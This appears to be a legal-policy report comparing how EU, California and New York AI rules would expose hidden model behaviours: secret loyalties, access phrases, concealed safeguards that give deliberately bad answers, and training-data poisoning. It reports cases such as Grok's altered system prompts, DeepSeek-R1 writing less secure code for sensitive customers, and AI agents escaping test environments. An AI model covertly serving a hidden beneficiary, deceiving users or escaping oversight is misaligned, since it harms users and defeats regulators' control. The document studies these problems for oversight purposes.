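Three days is little time to work out what triggers a behaviour, let alone whom it serves, so the first report might contain little more than the date and a short statement that the model had evaded monitoring. The developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more, but the act does not require one. New York could therefore learn of a secret loyalty sooner than California but never find out whom it served.

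### What the amendment removed

The December version contained several duties that might have revealed a hidden behaviour. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act: New Compliance Requirements For Frontier AI Developers* describes one, a duty to test a model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Mondaq's other summary adds that developers had to describe their testing procedures in detail, including how they tested whether a model could evade its user's control or help create another frontier model. A secret loyalty could lead a model to do both. But the developer would have run the tests itself, and the duty covered only risks of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, so it would not have covered product favouritism or an ownership mark.

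The record-keeping duty would have been more useful under an earlier version of the act. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that this version would have required developers to keep their safety documentation for five years and give unredacted copies to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Under the final act, developers must still keep the unredacted text, but no authority has an express right to read it. If a developer redacts a concealed safeguard, the state may therefore see only the redacted text, as the public does, unless it opens an investigation.

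The same summary lists a yearly audit by an independent third party, but this is less certain because summaries from those weeks do not always distinguish the signed text from other versions of the bill. The audit would have covered the developer's safety protocols. An auditor checking them might have found a concealed safeguard, but would have had little reason to look for a loyalty that the protocols never mentioned.

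The list of reportable incidents also shrank. According to a National Law Review summary, the December version included unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of the controls that limit who can modify one. An incident could qualify if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. If an employee had bypassed those controls to give a model a dangerous loyalty, the incident would have been reportable once the company found out. A stranger's use of a leaked access phrase to get help with hacking might also have been reportable. The final act drops unauthorised use from the list and counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury.

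The summary also describes a ban on knowingly making materially misleading omissions in documents produced under the act, but the final version refers only to false or misleading statements. An omission can still make a statement misleading, but the Attorney General now has to identify the statement. The final version also drops protection for employees who report dangers. However, Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the Attorney General's new enforcement unit has encouraged complaints from people who work in the industry.

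At the end of October 2026, two legislators introduced a RAISE Act 2.0 that would go further than the original bill. It would have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that a senior officer would also have to certify a developer's filings. Neither account mentions a duty to describe triggers or beneficiaries. Certification could still matter, because an officer who had to sign a risk assessment would have a personal reason to ask what the company had trained its model to do.

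### Could the new office require a statement on triggers?

DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, implements the act. Hochul appointed the office's first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Large developers pay the office's costs in proportional shares. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act: OpenAI, Anthropic must register* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems.

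DIGIT's power to make rules could matter more for hidden behaviours than any of the differences in reporting. The rulemaking section in New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly companion to the amending bill, allows the office to adopt rules to implement the act. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they will facilitate safety and transparency, consistent with the act's underlying purpose.

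Morrison Foerster reads the section on DIGIT's rules as a power to impose additional requirements, and that is the better reading. DIGIT could then require every large developer to state whether it has trained a frontier model to respond to an undisclosed trigger, or to advance anybody's interests covertly. A developer might object that one sentence lets DIGIT "adopt" rules, but the next only lets it "consider" additional requirements. On that view, DIGIT could only study such a requirement and recommend it to the legislature. It can do that anyway in the yearly report it must produce from 2028, so the second sentence would have almost no purpose.

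A second objection is that a statement about hidden triggers would demand more than the section's examples, which are providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. But the examples follow the words "including but not limited to", and the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" in its findings. A question that every large developer has to answer in the same form fits that description well.

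The act's purpose imposes a firmer limit. Its findings concern catastrophic risk and public safety, so a rule on triggers that could contribute to catastrophic risk should survive a challenge. Such a rule could cover the concealed safeguard, an access phrase for hacking, and a loyalty that might lead a model to sabotage a power grid. A rule that also covered shopping advice, or a loyalty that could only influence elections, would be much harder to justify. A court could find that DIGIT had decided a policy question that belonged to the legislature. DIGIT might partly answer this objection by arguing that it needs to know about every covert loyalty to judge which are dangerous, since the same disposition may be harmless in a chatbot and catastrophic in an agent that maintains critical software.

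DIGIT could therefore probably require a statement on dangerous triggers and who benefits from them without new legislation, but no court has interpreted the power. As of December 2026, DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rule. National Law Review cites only guidance from the department on routine matters, such as the deadline for summaries of risk from internal use, which is 30 days after each quarter.

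### What developers must say about their owners

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of the developer, and everyone who did so in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 per cent.

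This could help an investigator who suspects a secret loyalty but doesn't know whom it serves. If a foreign state's investment fund holds 8 per cent of a private developer, the fund appears on the list, and the investigator can test whether the model treats that state unusually well. The names of former owners are useful too, because a loyalty can remain in a model after the owner it serves has sold its shares.

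But a beneficiary need not own any of the company. A chief executive might hold less than 5 per cent, and a state could obtain a loyalty by bribing or threatening an engineer. The list is even less useful for publicly traded companies, where a founder may have control through shares with extra votes despite owning much less than half of the company. In many public companies nobody owns 50 per cent, so the list would be empty.

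DIGIT might be able to ask about beneficiaries more quickly through the registration form than through a new rule. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the act's list is a minimum and DIGIT could add a question about covert loyalties. A developer could object, with some force, that every item on the list concerns the company's identity, and that a question about how its models behave therefore needs a formal rule.

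The portal for these filings is behind a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily check whether the form already includes further questions. If it included one about loyalties, a developer that gave a false answer could face a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day it left the answer uncorrected. The Attorney General could also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, if a court agreed that a false statement was not a "compliant document".

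## What if only a few insiders know, or nobody intended the behaviour?

The duties fall on companies, and what a company knows or intends depends on the people in it. Leadership may have ordered a hidden behaviour, an employee or small group may have installed it without authority, or it may have emerged from the training data without anyone intending it. Leaving the behaviour out of the documentation could be dishonest in the first case but an honest omission in the last.

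EU law and the state laws both excuse some honest mistakes. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks its duties or supplies incorrect information. The states' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith.

The good-faith exception in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to the rule on statements, and the New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows the same structure. Good faith is therefore not an express defence for a developer that breaks its own frontier AI framework or fails to report an incident.

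### Leadership ordered it

If a company's leaders order a secret loyalty, the company intends it. A Model Report that omits it is incomplete, and a model specification that says the model puts the user's interests first is false. The company probably can't excuse itself by showing that the staff who wrote those documents believed them. American courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, that a company can be fined even if its management body didn't know of the infringement. Nobody has yet tested either principle on AI documentation.

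If a chief executive gives the order privately and hides it from the board, it is unclear whether the company made the decision. The state laws don't define "unauthorized", so the answer may depend on the company's internal rules. For example, if the company's framework promises that two reviewers will approve every change to a model's weights, and the chief executive tells an engineer to skip them, the company has arguably broken its framework even though its most senior executive gave the order. The breach is much harder to show if the executive gets the approvals by describing the training run as a routine update.

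The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers this problem better than the state laws do. Its definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by people with access to sensitive resources, with senior management as the first example. A signatory therefore can't assume that an order is safe because it came from a senior manager.

### An employee acted without authority

xAI's chatbot Grok provides two examples from 2025, both involving the system prompt. In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said in a statement on X that someone had made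 an unauthorised modification to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change had circumvented its review process for prompts.

In both cases, somebody evidently intended the instruction. xAI says its leaders did not, but it didn't name the person responsible for the May change or publish evidence that would let outsiders check. A company that had ordered such a change would have a strong reason to blame an employee, so regulators would need access logs and messages to tell whether the company ordered it or an employee acted alone.

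Neither episode tested the laws, because the Code's duties and SB 53 did not yet apply. If a signatory had the same problem today, its Model Report would contain the wrong system prompt as soon as the employee changed it. The report would still correctly describe how the company intended the model to operate, but its account of the model's tendencies could be wrong. Whether the company was negligent would depend largely on how easily one person could bypass its controls.

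The state exception similarly depends on how hard the company looked. If an engineer secretly installed a loyalty and the company honestly denies it, the exception protects the company only if it had made a serious effort to find out. According to the National Law Review, the December 2025 version of New York's act prohibited only statements and omissions that a developer made "knowingly". The final act drops that word, so a careless denial can break the rule even if everyone who approved it believed it.

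New York's final act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A company could use this provision to blame a rogue engineer for an attack, but doing so wouldn't make its earlier denial true. SB 53 has no such provision.

When outsiders modify a model, the original developer may have no way of knowing what they did. Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, said that an incident report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amending bill does not include this wording, but it does not stop a developer from stating those limits. A developer could not have relied on the memorandum's wording in a case like Grok's, because an employee is not an unaffiliated third party.

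### Nobody chose it

In July 2025, just after the release of Grok 4, Grok sometimes searched for Musk's statements before giving its opinion on a contested subject. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and found a search for Musk's posts in the visible record of its work. The system prompt he obtained contained no instruction to do this, and he thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

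xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. It said that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions of its own as an AI, but knew that xAI had made it, and so looked for the views of xAI or Musk in order to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt. If this account is right, nobody decided that the model should defer to its owner. The effect resembled a loyalty, although it was hardly secret, since users could see the searches.

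The evidence on DeepSeek-R1 is more systematic. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported tests in which it gave the model coding tasks and added irrelevant details, some of which concerned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. It tested the downloadable model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not explain the results. Without the added details, 19 per cent of responses contained vulnerable code. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

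CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but the experiment measured behaviour, not intent, so this is a hypothesis. Some of the behaviour may well have been deliberate and the rest accidental. A developer might intend a model to avoid Falun Gong without realising that the same training makes its code for Tibetan customers less secure.

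For a behaviour that nobody chose, the parts of the EU documents that concern intention can be entirely correct. The specification says what the developer wanted, and the design choices are the ones it made. Other parts don't depend on intention. A Model Report has to describe the model's propensities, and the Code's examples include discriminatory bias and a lack of performance reliability. Worse code for people in Tibet fits both. Downstream companies also need to understand a model's limitations under Article 53, whatever caused them. (R1 is openly released, so that duty would apply to it only if it counted as a model with systemic risk.)

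A developer can't describe a flaw it hasn't found, but Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run open-ended tests to identify "unexpected behaviours". A signatory that tested its model's coding only with neutral prompts could miss what CrowdStrike found, and it is debatable whether that would be negligent. The standard should become stricter as such findings accumulate, because a developer that has read CrowdStrike's results knows what kinds of prompts to try.

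The state laws require much less. A slightly higher rate of insecure code is unlikely to appear in a summary of catastrophic risk, and a company that honestly overlooks it has probably not made a misleading statement. Once the company knows, the good-faith exception no longer protects it if it denies the problem. If it keeps the behaviour because it likes the result, the behaviour is no longer unintended, and under the Code the specification should cover it as fully as a planned one.

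### Looking for tampering

The Code mentions checks on training data twice. Measure 3.1 lists reviews for "data poisoning or tampering" among several methods of gathering information about a systemic risk, and signatories can choose other methods. Appendix 4.4 is stricter, listing checks of training data for signs of tampering as a way to reduce the risk of sabotage. A signatory that doesn't do these checks must achieve the same objective another way and justify the substitute in its Model Report.

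Such a check could find an engineer's unauthorised examples, particularly if the reviewer can compare the data with a record of what the company approved. It will miss a loyalty that leadership ordered if the reviewer treats approved data as clean. It also won't explain a side effect like the one CrowdStrike proposed, because there may be no tampering to find. Banerjee and Aarne note that small amounts of poisoned data become harder to find by sampling as datasets grow, and cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from minimal poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

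Measure 6.1 requires signatories to define which attackers their security protects against, and insiders must be among them. The listed measures include:

- background checks on people who may get access to unreleased weights
- training staff to recognise and report insider threats
- limits on how many people have less protected access to the weights
- periodic tests of staff integrity.

These measures work better against a spy or a disgruntled engineer than against a chief executive, who may control the budget and careers of the people running them. Babuschkin's account of the February change to Grok shows another limitation. An employee who thinks a change will help the company is hardly conducting a "hostile" operation, but can introduce the same behaviour that a saboteur would.

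Most of the Code's detailed security measures are meant to prevent theft. For example, signatories must keep a registry of where the weights are stored, but the appendix doesn't require a record of who added which training data and why. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of the data's origin, along with logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. These would help distinguish the three situations, since they could show whether a manager approved the data, an employee added it secretly, or it came in with a large web scrape.

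The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one, but less sense for a loyalty, which can do harm in a popular product even when a better model is available.

### Promises about weights and governance

Two of the ten topics in the state laws' frameworks are relevant to insiders: the security of unreleased weights against unauthorised modification, and the internal governance that ensures a developer follows its own procedures. The first topic covers an engineer fine-tuning a loyalty into an unreleased model, but not a change to a system prompt, as in the Grok cases, because that leaves the weights unchanged.

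Neither law sets a minimum standard for these protections. A developer could promise a tamper-proof log and two approvals for every training run, or describe its security much more loosely. The stronger promise creates evidence about who knew what, but also gives the developer more ways to break the law. If an engineer evades a control, the company can argue that it complied with its framework and was the victim of a crime, but only if it actually operated the control.

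### Would an engineer who spoke up be protected?

If controls like these fail, the best evidence of a secret loyalty may come from someone who saw it being installed. California legislators had heard this concern before SB 53, when an Assembly analysis of the earlier bill, SB 1047, quoted a 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that companies had "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks.

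Suppose an engineer at a Californian developer finds training examples that teach a model to favour a politician when voters ask about an election. This harm falls below the catastrophic threshold.

SB 53's special protection probably doesn't help. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and an engineer who prepares training data may not be one. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to a California Legislature analysis. Even a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

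The second ground can work for a loyalty that only affects elections, but the protection can be weakest when leadership ordered it. If someone installed the loyalty by evading controls promised in the framework, a covered employee could report a suspected breach of the framework. But if leadership approved the change through the normal procedure and published nothing misleading about catastrophic risk, there may be no violation of SB 53 to report.

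California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap. As METR explains, it protects all employees based in the state who report a suspected violation of SB 53 or any other state or federal statute. The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, but doesn't have to prove it. That is easy enough if the company advertises the model as politically neutral, because the advertising may break consumer law. If the company has never claimed neutrality, the engineer might struggle to name a statute that the loyalty breaks.

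The RAISE Act's special whistleblower protection, which New York dropped, covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, still applies.

| Protection | Who can use it | Does it cover the election loyalty? |
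|---|---|---|
| SB 53's special rules | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if the developer also appears to have violated SB 53 |
| California's general law | All employees based in California | Yes, if the engineer reasonably suspects that it breaks some statute |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that it breaks a law; otherwise only if it endangers public health or safety |
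| EU Whistleblower Directive | People in a work relationship covered by EU law | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that hiding it breaches the AI Act |
| Code of Practice | Anyone who reports work-related information to the authorities | Only if it concerns systemic risk, and the engineer may be unable to enforce it |

The EU's directive gives the engineer the simplest case, because it covers breaches of the AI Act generally and has no threshold for casualties or damage. Leaving an important loyalty out of the technical documentation is arguably such a breach. The AI Office has an online tool for reports. But an engineer employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract would normally have to rely on American law, even if the model is sold in Europe. The Code's promise not to retaliate is weaker still, since it appears only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

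California's special rules also limit who can receive a report. A covered employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to a journalist. METR suggests that Illinois may allow a wider range of recipients, because its amended whistleblower law doesn't specify who must receive a report about a violation of its AI act.

Large developers in California must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. That exception helps an employee who knows that the behaviour benefits the chief executive, but one who has found only some strange training data, and doesn't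 know whom it benefits, could alert the person who ordered it.

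## Who would see the disclosure, and what may be withheld?

In the EU, if a developer honestly documented a hidden behaviour, officials would normally be the first outsiders to read about it, and the public might never see it. In California and New York, the developer publishes most of its documents itself, but it can redact passages, and no official routinely sees the redacted text.

### What the AI Office receives

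The AI Office receives a developer's basic technical documentation only on request, but signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* send it two documents without being asked. They send their safety and security framework within five business days of approving it, and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 1.4 calls for unredacted access to the framework. Measure 7.7 allows redactions in the Model Report only if they are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject".

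A signatory can't redact part of a Model Report to protect a trade secret, such as a valuable training method. This rule applies only to what the report has to contain, so a developer that explains how an access phrase works without printing the phrase has not redacted anything. The AI Office could ask for the phrase separately if it wanted to test the model.

A signatory may also submit the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to release the model, but it can omit the model specification and the list of safety mitigations, the two parts most likely to mention a hidden behaviour. People could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office received either part.

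The AI Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, governs what the AI Office does with this information. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the article as requiring authorities to protect confidential information without hindering enforcement. The post argues that companies have the advantage in practice, because they can often obstruct access merely by asserting that something is secret. This criticism applies more to information that the AI Office has to request, where a company can dispute each item, than to the Model Report, which signatories have already agreed not to redact for commercial reasons.

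The AI Office could act on a secret loyalty without publishing anything about it. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and people who had relied on the model might never learn why. A journalist could request the Model Report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. A covert loyalty would be a strong reason to release the report, but the journalist would have to argue for release without having read it.

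### Downstream companies and the public

Trade secrets matter more when the reader is a company that builds products on the model. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories give these companies the relevant documentation under confidentiality safeguards, and answer further questions without prejudice to trade secrets. If the safeguards bind the recipient, a provider can't easily claim that telling one customer about a trigger would make it public.

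*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) treats trade secrets as a conditional limit on transparency under Article 53. It discusses *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 case about a person who failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract and wanted to know why. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The AI Office could settle a dispute over disclosing a trigger similarly, by reading the full description and deciding how much the downstream company needs. However, the ruling interprets data protection law, so it doesn't oblige anyone to follow that procedure under the AI Act.

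A downstream company that learned about the concealed safeguard in confidence might be unable to tell its customers why some chemistry answers are poor, but it could at least stop using the model for chemistry.

The public has the weakest claim to disclosure. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that counts as at least as safe as an existing reference model. A published summary must describe the safety mitigations at a high level. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken a mitigation, and Measure 10.2 doesn't require it to mark or explain the removals. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory makes that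 judgement first.

### Redactions in California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The New York State Senate's amending bill has almost identical wording. In both states, the redaction must be "necessary", and the developer must describe the redaction's "character and justification" as far as the reason for it allows.

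No official has to approve a redaction. If one is unjustified, the Attorney General could sue the developer for failing to publish a compliant document, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction. The developer has to keep the redacted text for five years, but neither law specifies when that period begins. If it begins at publication, a developer could delete the text while people were still using the model. The EU Code's ten-year minimum retention period begins the day the model goes on the market.

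Neither state routinely receives the unredacted framework or transparency report. New York's act doesn't specify whether frameworks would have to be unredacted if the state's office used its rulemaking power to collect them.

The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer "publishes", so it doesn't let developers redact the incident reports and internal-use summaries that the states receive in private. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries. New York's office can share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, so more officials could see an admission about a dangerous internal model there. The public will get only anonymised yearly figures on incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

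| Document | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold | Must it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety and security framework | AI Office | Nothing | Not applicable |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | What national security laws binding the signatory require | The Code doesn't require it |
| EU serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | What other EU law requires | The Code doesn't require it |
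| EU public summaries | Public, if necessary | Details that would weaken mitigations; sensitive commercial information | The Code doesn't require it |
| State frameworks and transparency reports | Public | What is necessary on one of the five grounds | Yes, as far as the reason allows |
| State incident reports and internal-use summaries | State office | No express right to redact | Not applicable |

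Where the law accepts a general description, as California's often does, the duty to explain redactions will make a less candid document look more open than a fuller one. A developer that writes a full account and redacts a paragraph has to tell readers that something is missing, which invites questions. It could avoid this by writing one vague sentence, which would leave nothing to redact or explain.

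### Can a developer publish the behaviour but not the trigger?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An access phrase or ownership mark can meet that standard if the phrase is long and random.

The texts allow this kind of partial disclosure, and the state laws come close to requiring it. Suppose a transparency report has to mention that some customers can unlock help with hacking with a secret phrase. The developer needs to redact the phrase for cybersecurity, but usually not the sentence about those customers. Publishing that sentence could lead people to search for the phrase. This is a real concern if the phrase is short enough to guess, but the developer should then choose one that is harder to guess. In the EU, Measure 10.2 lets a signatory publish the sentence and remove the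 phrase, but it doesn't clearly prevent the signatory from removing both.

Product favouritism is different because its trigger is just a shopping question. Disclosing the slant reveals most of what there is to know, so a developer may try to claim the slant itself as a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information can qualify if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A hidden slant fits this definition well, since it is worth more while shoppers don't know about it.

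The directive does not override laws that require companies to give information to authorities in the public interest, so the trade secret claim would not keep the slant from the AI Office, though it might keep it out of a public summary. In the United States, a court would probably be reluctant to protect a company's deception of its own customers as a trade secret. The question may never arise under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither requires the developer to publish the slant.

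### The concealed safeguard

To keep a safeguard concealed, a developer would have to hide both the signs of weapons work that trigger it and the fact that the model responds with bad answers.

In the EU, the AI Office should receive both in the Model Report. The developer could redact the list of signs only if a national security law required it, which might happen if the list drew on classified information about nuclear weapons. In the public summary, "We train the model to limit its help with weapons" would be enough, and the developer could rely on Measure 10.2 to remove the rest.

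The same sentence is probably enough in California, so the developer has nothing to redact there. In New York, the framework probably has to mention the deception if it is a regular practice. The developer can redact that passage for public safety and add a note such as "We have removed details of a safeguard against weapons misuse because publication would help people get round it." Readers would then learn that an undisclosed safeguard exists, but not that it involves deliberately bad answers. A shorter note might be lawful if this one revealed too much, but a developer would struggle to justify removing the passage without any note.

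The need for secrecy is debatable. A weapons builder who no longer trusted the model might stop using it, so publication could deter people the safeguard would otherwise have to deceive. But a builder who knew about the safeguard could check each answer elsewhere or switch to another model, and honest chemists would lose confidence in the model's advice. The developer can reasonably prefer secrecy, but in New York it has to show that secrecy is necessary, and the state would have trouble judging that without the full text.

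### A loyalty installed by secret order

There is no public evidence that a government has ordered a developer to train a loyalty into a model, but governments have tried to make companies secretly change their products. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, ministers can issue a notice requiring a company to maintain certain technical capabilities, and the company may not reveal the notice without permission. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice concerning encrypted cloud backups. Apple then stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain.

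Suppose a government uses a law like this to make a developer train its model to plant weaknesses in software written for foreign customers. If the developer has signed the Code and the law forbids it to reveal the order, Measure 7.7 allows it to redact the loyalty from its Model Report. The exception isn't limited to the laws of EU countries, so British, American or Chinese law could qualify. But a law has to require the redaction, so an intelligence agency's informal request for discretion isn't enough.

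This exception excuses the developer from telling the AI Office about the loyalty, but the developer must still assess the risk and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. The exception also doesn't cover the Code's other documents. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, which has to describe any process by which governments influence release decisions. If the loyalty later contributes to a serious incident, the developer may redact its incident report only to comply with EU law. A developer bound by an American secrecy order might then have to choose between breaking its promise under the Code and committing a crime at home.

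Article 2(3) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) exempts AI systems that are on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A system built only for an army could qualify, but a model that the public also uses does not, even if one of its hidden behaviours serves an intelligence agency. The exemption also refers to AI systems, whereas the documentation duties discussed here apply to general-purpose models.

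A loyalty ordered by an EU country is harder to classify, because Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever "type of entity" they entrust with the work. A developer acting on a French order could argue that this includes a private company, and that the Act can't make it reveal what France told it to do. The AI Office could cite *Privacy International* (2020), in which the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when Britain, then bound by it, made telecoms companies hand data to its security agencies. That case concerned a different law, which lacked the "type of entity" wording, so it doesn't settle the point. A developer acting on an American or Chinese order can't use this argument, because the provision protects only member states' powers. It would still have to give the AI Office whatever the Act requires, even where the Code permits a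 redaction.

In California and New York, what the developer may withhold depends on whether the federal government ordered the loyalty. If it did, the exclusion for lawful federal activity may let the developer leave the loyalty out of its risk assessments. But the developer may find it hard to judge whether the activity is lawful when it can't discuss the order with outsiders. If a document would otherwise have to mention the loyalty, the developer can redact the passage for national security or to comply with federal law. California's exception for federal contracts doesn't apply, since an order is not a contract.

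Neither state accepts a foreign government's secrecy law as a ground for redaction. If a British order created a catastrophic risk that the developer had to describe, the developer would have to find another ground for redaction or break either the state's disclosure law or the British secrecy law. Whichever government gave the order, the redaction clauses let a developer remove a true statement but not replace it with a false one. For example, a developer that may redact a paragraph about the loyalty could not rely on those clauses to write that its model serves only its users.

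## Could a regulator or auditor find a behaviour that was left out?

A developer that leaves a hidden behaviour out of its documents runs little risk unless somebody else can find it. In the EU, the AI Office can question the developer and then test the model. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials the power to test models. Even testing may not reveal the behaviour, because in published experiments, auditors who didn't already know what to look for have often found nothing.

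### Questions a developer has to answer

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company for information beyond the required documentation if the Commission needs it to assess compliance. The company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong (European Commission, *Article 91*).

Asking a developer directly whether it has trained the model to favour anyone covertly leaves it with fewer excuses than the documentation duties do. It could defend an omission from the documentation by arguing that the trigger wasn't a "key design choice", but that argument wouldn't excuse a false answer.

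The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the same as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A company might escape a fine if an executive had deceived it and it hadn't been negligent.

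Time limits also matter, because a hidden loyalty can go undetected for years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If a provider gave a false answer in 2027 and the loyalty came to light in 2033, the Commission would normally be too late to fine it for that answer. An investigative step, such as a further request, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten in most cases. If the breach is continuing, the five years begin only when the breach ends, and a provider that keeps selling a model with false documentation is arguably still in breach. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

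### What the AI Office has asked so far

Mondaq's date of 29 August 2026 for the AI Office's first formal requests is probably wrong. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that the AI Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55.

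After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, the AI Office asked both companies about the incidents. It sent further questions on 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

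Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The questions that have become public concern security, outside testing, monitoring and incidents, not whether a developer has deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into a model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The victims of those incidents could notice a break-in, but a shopper who gets slanted advice or a voter who gets a slightly biased answer has much less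 reason to complain.

The companies may also dispute how far the AI Office's powers extend. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model that is still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules would apply once such a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that view, the AI Office might have trouble investigating a loyalty in a model that was still in testing and hadn't affected the EU.

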